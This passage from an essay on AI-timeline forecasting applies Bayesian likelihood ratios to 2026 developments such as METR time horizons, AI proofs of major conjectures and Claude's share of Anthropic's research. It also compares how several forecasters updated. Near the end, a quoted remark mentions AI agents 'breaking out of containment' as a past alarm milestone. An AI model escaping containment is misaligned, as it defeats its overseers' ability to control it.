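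Cotra did something similar in January. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for possible acceleration, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours the following month, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

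The final score for 2026 is harder to judge. From May, METR warned on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, and by August it had added no newer model. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling every four months since May, it will reach about 12 hours by the end of December. Even a single doubling would take it past six hours, so the LEAP medians were very probably too low.

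A critic who accuses a forecaster with long timelines of underreacting to new results has to show that the results were surprising on the forecaster's own view. The forecaster may have expected fast progress on tasks that a computer can check and slow progress on judgement. Consistent with that expectation, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

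### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

AI forecasters' dates have not moved steadily earlier, as they should have if the forecasters had simply been slow to accept short timelines. Most people who published repeated forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 many moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Todd was an exception. Between January and April 2026, those who changed their dates moved them earlier again. The forecasters define AGI differently, and their updates are far from independent because they read the same measurements and each other's work. Still, anyone extrapolating the trend at the end of 2024 would have been wrong about 2025.

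The longest detailed record comes from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. These are the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI 50% likely:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
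| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

We cannot use the variance test to judge this table. Augenblick and Rabin show that no pattern of changes in a series of expected values can be ruled irrational unless we know how uncertain the forecaster was. Median dates are even less constrained. Suppose AGI has a 55% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 45% chance of arriving in 2060. The median is 2030, but a forecaster about to learn the true date should expect their next median to be 2043.5 on average. To make a record testable, a forecaster also needs to publish the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date.

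A forecaster can also update without changing the predicted date. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any month, two years without it should have moved the median two years later.

#### New evidence and new models

Only some of these changes were responses to news. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating AI's progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Lifland probably moved to 2038 because progress, including GPT-4, was faster than expected, but no longer remembers exactly. The next change, to 2035, came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Those people may have had good evidence, but Lifland probably already had some of it.

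From December 2024, Lifland's changes came largely from building and correcting forecasting models. Early versions of the *AI 2027* model gave shorter timelines than Lifland had expected, and AI scored higher on RE-Bench than Lifland would have guessed. Corrections to the model and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down then helped push Lifland's date back to 2033. Early results from a new model pushed it back to 2035. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. By November 2025 he was also citing the pace of events, which was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

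Correcting a model can be a good reason to change a forecast, but the resulting change is poor evidence of how the forecaster responds to news. For example, Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 does not mean that AI developments in 2025 had a large combined likelihood ratio in favour of long timelines.

Kokotajlo and colleagues' April 2026 update mixed the two kinds of change. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. In a simplified calculation, where the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at a constant rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours, the shorter doubling time makes the date 16 to 18 months earlier and the lower requirement another 6 to 9 months earlier, depending on which change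 is applied first. The group's full model does not assume constant doubling, so its total was smaller.

Most of the change therefore came from the doubling time. That estimate reflected new evidence, since three more models had continued the fast trend, and a reanalysis of old results. The lower requirement was a judgement about what an Automated Coder needs.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. The AI Futures Project attributed this update mainly to better modelling, including the three methods that gave similar dates. It also clarified that its forecasts now assumed development would go as fast as technically possible, without a government slowdown. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, but for any who had not, the August dates are not directly comparable with their earlier ones.

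Newspapers have mistaken similar differences for changes of mind. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but his median was 2028. Several articles in early 2026 compared that most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the delay. Some also attributed the default dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates were based on Lifland's parameters.

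A forecaster can avoid most of this confusion by changing one thing at a time. When new data arrive, they should first run the old model on them and record how much the forecast changes, which is the update due to evidence. They can then change the model or the definition and record the effect of that separately. Only the updates due to evidence belong in a test for underreaction or overreaction.

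## Working through a list of developments from 2026

This section applies the whole procedure to twelve developments from 2026, with the forecaster starting at 20% as usual. The list was compiled after the developments happened, not in January, so it leans towards results that made the news, although two of the twelve count against short timelines.

### The twelve developments

Five of the developments are mathematical. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, probably no fast method does even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof, described part of the construction as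 "alien craziness".

Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow notes that this result also had a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. On the same day OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models had found the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) accompanied its publication.

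On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude on the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The last mathematical item comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025.

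ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. Frontier models scored under 1% in March. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

METR's longest time horizon at 80% success doubled in the spring, to just over three hours.

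Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites this figure in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

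General-purpose language models can now control a simulated humanoid robot. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

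Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second. The figures come from a securities filing that Fortune (2026) covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

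### Giving each item a ratio

The ratios below are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Development | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five mathematical items | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| METR's time horizon | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude's share of research work | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Simulated humanoid | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Falling prices | 1.05 | 0.2 |
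| Slower revenue growth | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Mixed evidence on jobs | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Seven of the twelve developments are a little too strong to count as weak evidence. In the card experiment, a ratio of 1.3 is like drawing a spade from one of two 1,000-card decks, one with 565 spades and the other with 435. Claude's share of research work gets the highest ratio because it is the only item directly about automating AI research.

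The Riemann proof astonished many people, but their surprise doesn't show whether the ratio should be 1.3 or much higher. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. (OpenAI had solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September.) If our forecaster agreed with that 10%, a ratio of 1.3 means that they gave the event a probability of about 12.3% under the short hypothesis and 9.4% under the long one. A ratio of 3 would require 21.4% and 7.1%. Both pairs average 10% when weighted by the forecaster's prior, so the forecaster still has to decide how much more likely the proof was if full automation is near.

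The likelihood ratio for the revenue item can depend heavily on how the item is worded. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, and growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple it in another year. The same filing can be described as "slower growth", which suggests a ratio below one, or "twelvefold growth", which suggests a ratio above one. A better method is to ask what revenue we would have expected in January under each hypothesis. Superforecasters expected the leading companies to earn much less revenue than they did, so 0.9 may be too low.

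### How many items are in a release of hundreds of results?

The Unique Games proof was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Aaronson counted 372. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, and Williams reports 706 significant results. Quanta Magazine's figure was 377, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

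If each result were a separate item, these differences would matter a great deal. Even with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 each, 372 results would multiply the odds by about 40 and raise the forecast from 20% to 91%. Counting 722 papers would raise it to 99.7%.

But the results obviously share a cause. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them all to one internal model, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for an average result. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Once we know that OpenAI had a model this good at mathematics, we should expect it to solve many problems. The release therefore counts as one item, which the list already includes through the Unique Games proof.

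OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that 372 out of 4,000 is far below the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. To see why the failures matter, suppose the long hypothesis had predicted a success rate of exactly 9.3% and the short hypothesis a rate 1% higher in relative terms, or 9.39%. Each success then has a ratio of 1.01 and each failure a ratio of about 0.999. The 372 successes multiply the odds by about 40, but the 3,628 failures divide them by about 41. Together they barely change the forecast, because the result is what the long hypothesis predicted.

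The other results make the Unique Games proof somewhat better evidence, because they make it less likely that the model was just lucky with a problem that suited it. Leech and colleagues found that the release covered most broad areas of mathematics and included results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rate as most important. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for cases that break a conjecture. This breadth might justify raising the ratio from 1.3 to 1.4, but it would not justify adding hundreds of new entries.

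### Whether a second lab's refutation adds anything

Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, so the model could not have copied it.

The second refutation helps show whether this level of ability is common among leading labs or depends on something only OpenAI has. It doesn't make us any more confident that the hypothesis is false, because a computer had already checked OpenAI's proof.

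Suppose the probability that the ability is common is 0.6 under the short hypothesis and 0.4 under the long one. If it is common, each lab has a 50% chance of refuting the hypothesis this year, and if not, each has a 10% chance. One lab's success has a probability of 0.34 under the short hypothesis and 0.26 under the long one, a ratio of about 1.3. Success by two particular labs has probabilities of 0.154 and 0.106, a ratio of about 1.45. The second success multiplies the ratio by about 1.11. A third lab's success would multiply it by only about 1.03, because by then the forecaster would be almost sure the ability was common.

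The order of events also matters when a forecaster decides what is new. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released one later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two proofs give different numerical bounds, so neither lab was repeating the other's theorem. But by then everyone knew that both labs had very strong mathematical models, so a forecaster should give OpenAI's release a likelihood ratio very close to one. The shared date may only mean that Anthropic's announcement prompted OpenAI to publish a proof it already had.

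The Riemann proof on our list already showed that Anthropic's models can do exceptional mathematics. Anthropic's refutation adds to this because Claude found the core algorithm without human help. By contrast, Torres says Quanta Magazine's account of Alpöge's work on Riemann describes months of repeated, expert-guided effort with Claude. The refutation is less famous, but it may be better evidence for a forecast of full automation.

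### Combining the twelve items

| Method | Factor | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all twelve ratios | 8.1 | 67% |
| Count mathematics once, at 1.3 | 2.8 | 42% |
| Put mathematics, ARC-AGI-3 and the time horizon in one group, at 1.5 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Dismiss every item | 1 | 20% |

The first method is hard to defend because four of the five mathematical items came from OpenAI's models within about two months, and all five test whether AI can solve well-defined problems with checkable answers. Treating them as one item instead of five removes 4.6 of the 9.1 decibans, about half the total weight of evidence.

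Counting the five mathematical results as one development with a ratio of 1.3 is probably a little too cautious. Five results are better evidence of general mathematical ability than one, and in the example with two labs the combined ratio could be as high as 1.5. Using 1.5 for the mathematical group raises the total factor to 3.3 and the forecast to 45%. That update is large by the definition used here, while the update with 1.3 falls just short, but nobody can estimate these ratios precisely enough for the difference to matter much.

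The third method allows for the overlap between mathematics and other tests of general ability, but some overlap may remain. GPT-6.2 Astra produced both the ARC-AGI-3 score and the best humanoid result, so a strict forecaster would add the humanoid result to the group, lowering the forecast from 34% to 32%.

After this grouping, the most important remaining choice is the factor of 1.5 for Claude's share of Anthropic's research. Without it, the forecast falls from 34% to 26%. Someone who doubts that Claude models can fairly rate Claude's contribution has more reason to examine that number than the humanoid, prices, revenue and jobs combined. Those four nearly cancel out, so leaving them all out would only raise the forecast from 34% to 36%.

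The starting probability also matters. Under the third method, a forecaster who began at 10% would end at 19%, and one who began at 40% would end at 58%, even if they agreed on every ratio and every group.

#### Checking for overreaction

People in the card experiment exaggerated weak signals, and we can correct for this by reversing the curve fitted to their answers. A ratio that feels like 1.3 would become about 1.23, and one that feels like 1.1 would become about 1.06. Correcting all twelve ratios this way lowers the first method's forecast from 67% to 57%. The third method's forecast falls only from 34% to 33%, because it multiplies fewer small ratios together. The correction comes from an experiment with playing cards and may not suit AI news, but it gives another reason to group items before multiplying.

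#### Checking for dismissal

Someone who stays at 20% needs a reason that covers the whole list. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said to panic at events such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving Millennium Prize problems. He criticises a "neverending shell game" in which people call each advance unsurprising and then choose another that would change their minds.

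Naming a milestone in advance guards against hindsight bias, but people may have chosen the milestone for a bad reason. Many assumed that an AI would need very general intelligence to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Williams raises the possibility that the ability needed does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, the proof deserves a lower ratio than people would have given it in advance. To avoid the shell game, the forecaster should apply the same reasoning to the next mathematical result before it arrives, and say which kind of result would still count.

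### Forecasters who saw the same year

We can't compare the table directly with real forecasters' methods, because they rarely publish a ratio for each development. The essay *We need Git for AI Timelines* argues that quarterly updates hide which development changed a forecast and by how much. It proposes that forecasters record each change with a short explanation, as programmers do when they change code. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group could probably publish small changes as they happened, but was wary of the extra work.

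#### Ryan Greenblatt

Greenblatt comes closest to providing such a record. In early 2026, Greenblatt raised the forecast for 2028 from 15% to about 26%, which changed the odds about as much as the third method does. The similarity is a coincidence, because the change came before nearly everything on our list.

Greenblatt's largest error was about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The Redwood Research post puts AI's time horizon on these tasks, at 50% success, at roughly 20 times its time horizon on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected about four times. Greenblatt concluded from this that AI was more capable overall than expected, that its time horizon could grow faster than exponentially in at least one area, and that better tools for organising its work could get much more out of it. These conclusions should count as a single item because they all come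 from one finding.

#### Dwarkesh Patel

Patel's view changed more. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel doesn't say how likely either outcome seemed by a fixed date before and after the change, so we can only guess at the size of the update. A move from 30% to 70%, for example, would multiply the odds by more than five.

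Mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Patel also cites METR's study of Anthropic, the 26% figure, and OpenAI's finding that the heaviest users among its researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day over the summer. Much of this is already on our list, so we should not count Patel's change of mind as a thirteenth item.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes having argued for a year and a half that current models' poor ability to learn limits their productivity. Patel now argues that AI research depends less than other work on the abilities models lack. This is partly a change in how Patel thinks AI progress works, and it raises the likelihood ratios for mathematical results that someone else might think had little to do with AI research.

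#### Ege Erdil

The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, gives more than 50%. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, and in practical terms they may be right, since both think the risk is high enough to need a plan. But their odds differ by a factor of at least four, which is more than a large update.

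Erdil puts full automation in 2040, but expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone with these expectations has little reason to change their mind when a model does well on ARC-AGI-3 or moves a simulated humanoid, because both results were likely on their version of the long hypothesis and so have likelihood ratios close to one. Erdil's 2040 date may also refer to a wider range of work than AI research, in which case it is compatible with a higher probability for the short hypothesis than it first suggests.

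### If skill at verifiable tasks does not carry over

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, such as choosing a research question. A task is verifiable if its answer is easy to check, as with a proof or a program that has to pass a set of tests.

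Greenblatt's post helps explain how such a gap could arise. When answers are easy to check, a company can use them to train the model. The model can also check its work as it goes and retry after mistakes, so a few bad decisions do little harm. Neither is possible when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good. Greenblatt found that models' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

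If this gap is wide, the mathematical items need new ratios. Suppose our forecaster's ratio of 1.3 came from giving a typical mathematical result a probability of 0.65 under the short hypothesis and 0.50 under the long one. Someone who thinks AI can master mathematics without coming close to full automation would give the same result a higher probability under the long hypothesis, perhaps 0.62, which lowers the ratio to 0.65 / 0.62, or about 1.05.

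The time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 also measure tasks with answers that testers can check. If we reduce all seven ratios to 1.05, give the single large group 1.1 and leave everything else unchanged, the forecasts become:

| Method | Original ratios | Verifiable tasks reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything | 67% | 33% |
| Count mathematics once | 42% | 29% |
| One group for mathematics, ARC-AGI-3 and the time horizon | 34% | 28% |

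The choice of grouping now changes the forecast by only five points, down from 33. Most of the remaining update comes from Claude's share of research work. If Claude mainly led the parts that were easy to check, the ratio for that development should fall too. At a ratio of 1.2, the three forecasts would be between 24% and 28%.

Kapoor and colleagues' view also weakens one item that counted against short timelines, AI's weak effect on jobs. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. If they are right, a weak effect on jobs is likely under both hypotheses, and its ratio should be closer to 1 than 0.9 is.

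#### How much of AI research is verifiable

Patel accepts much of the criticism but draws the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes a model better. Patel therefore thinks that solving long lists of well-defined problems would be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics.

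Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Patel sees AI research as full of easy discoveries that take persistence and an ability to connect known ideas, both of which AI has shown in mathematics.

Greenblatt is less sure that the comparison holds. Most machine learning research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement in choosing ideas, setting up experiments and interpreting results. An AI can check thousands of possible proofs with little compute, but it can't do thousands of full-sized training runs to see which method works. But Greenblatt thinks that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which fast engineers with only moderate judgement could speed up a lot.

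In Greenblatt's own tests, AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on two very large software projects. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. The research result comes from one task with early 2026 models, so it is limited evidence about models at the end of the year.

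#### The item missing from the list

None of the twelve developments directly tests open-ended research. METR tested it directly in November by checking whether models could design useful AI evaluations, and the models failed. If the forecaster thinks this failure had a probability of 0.60 under the short hypothesis and 0.86 under the long one, the ratio is about 0.7. Including that ratio in the third method with the reduced ratios lowers the forecast from 28% to 21%.

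This forecaster's estimate barely changes, and neither does that of someone who dismissed every item, but the two would respond very differently to a success. If the same probabilities applied to METR's next test and a model passed it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.40 / 0.14, or about 2.9, and this forecaster's estimate would rise from 21% to 44%.
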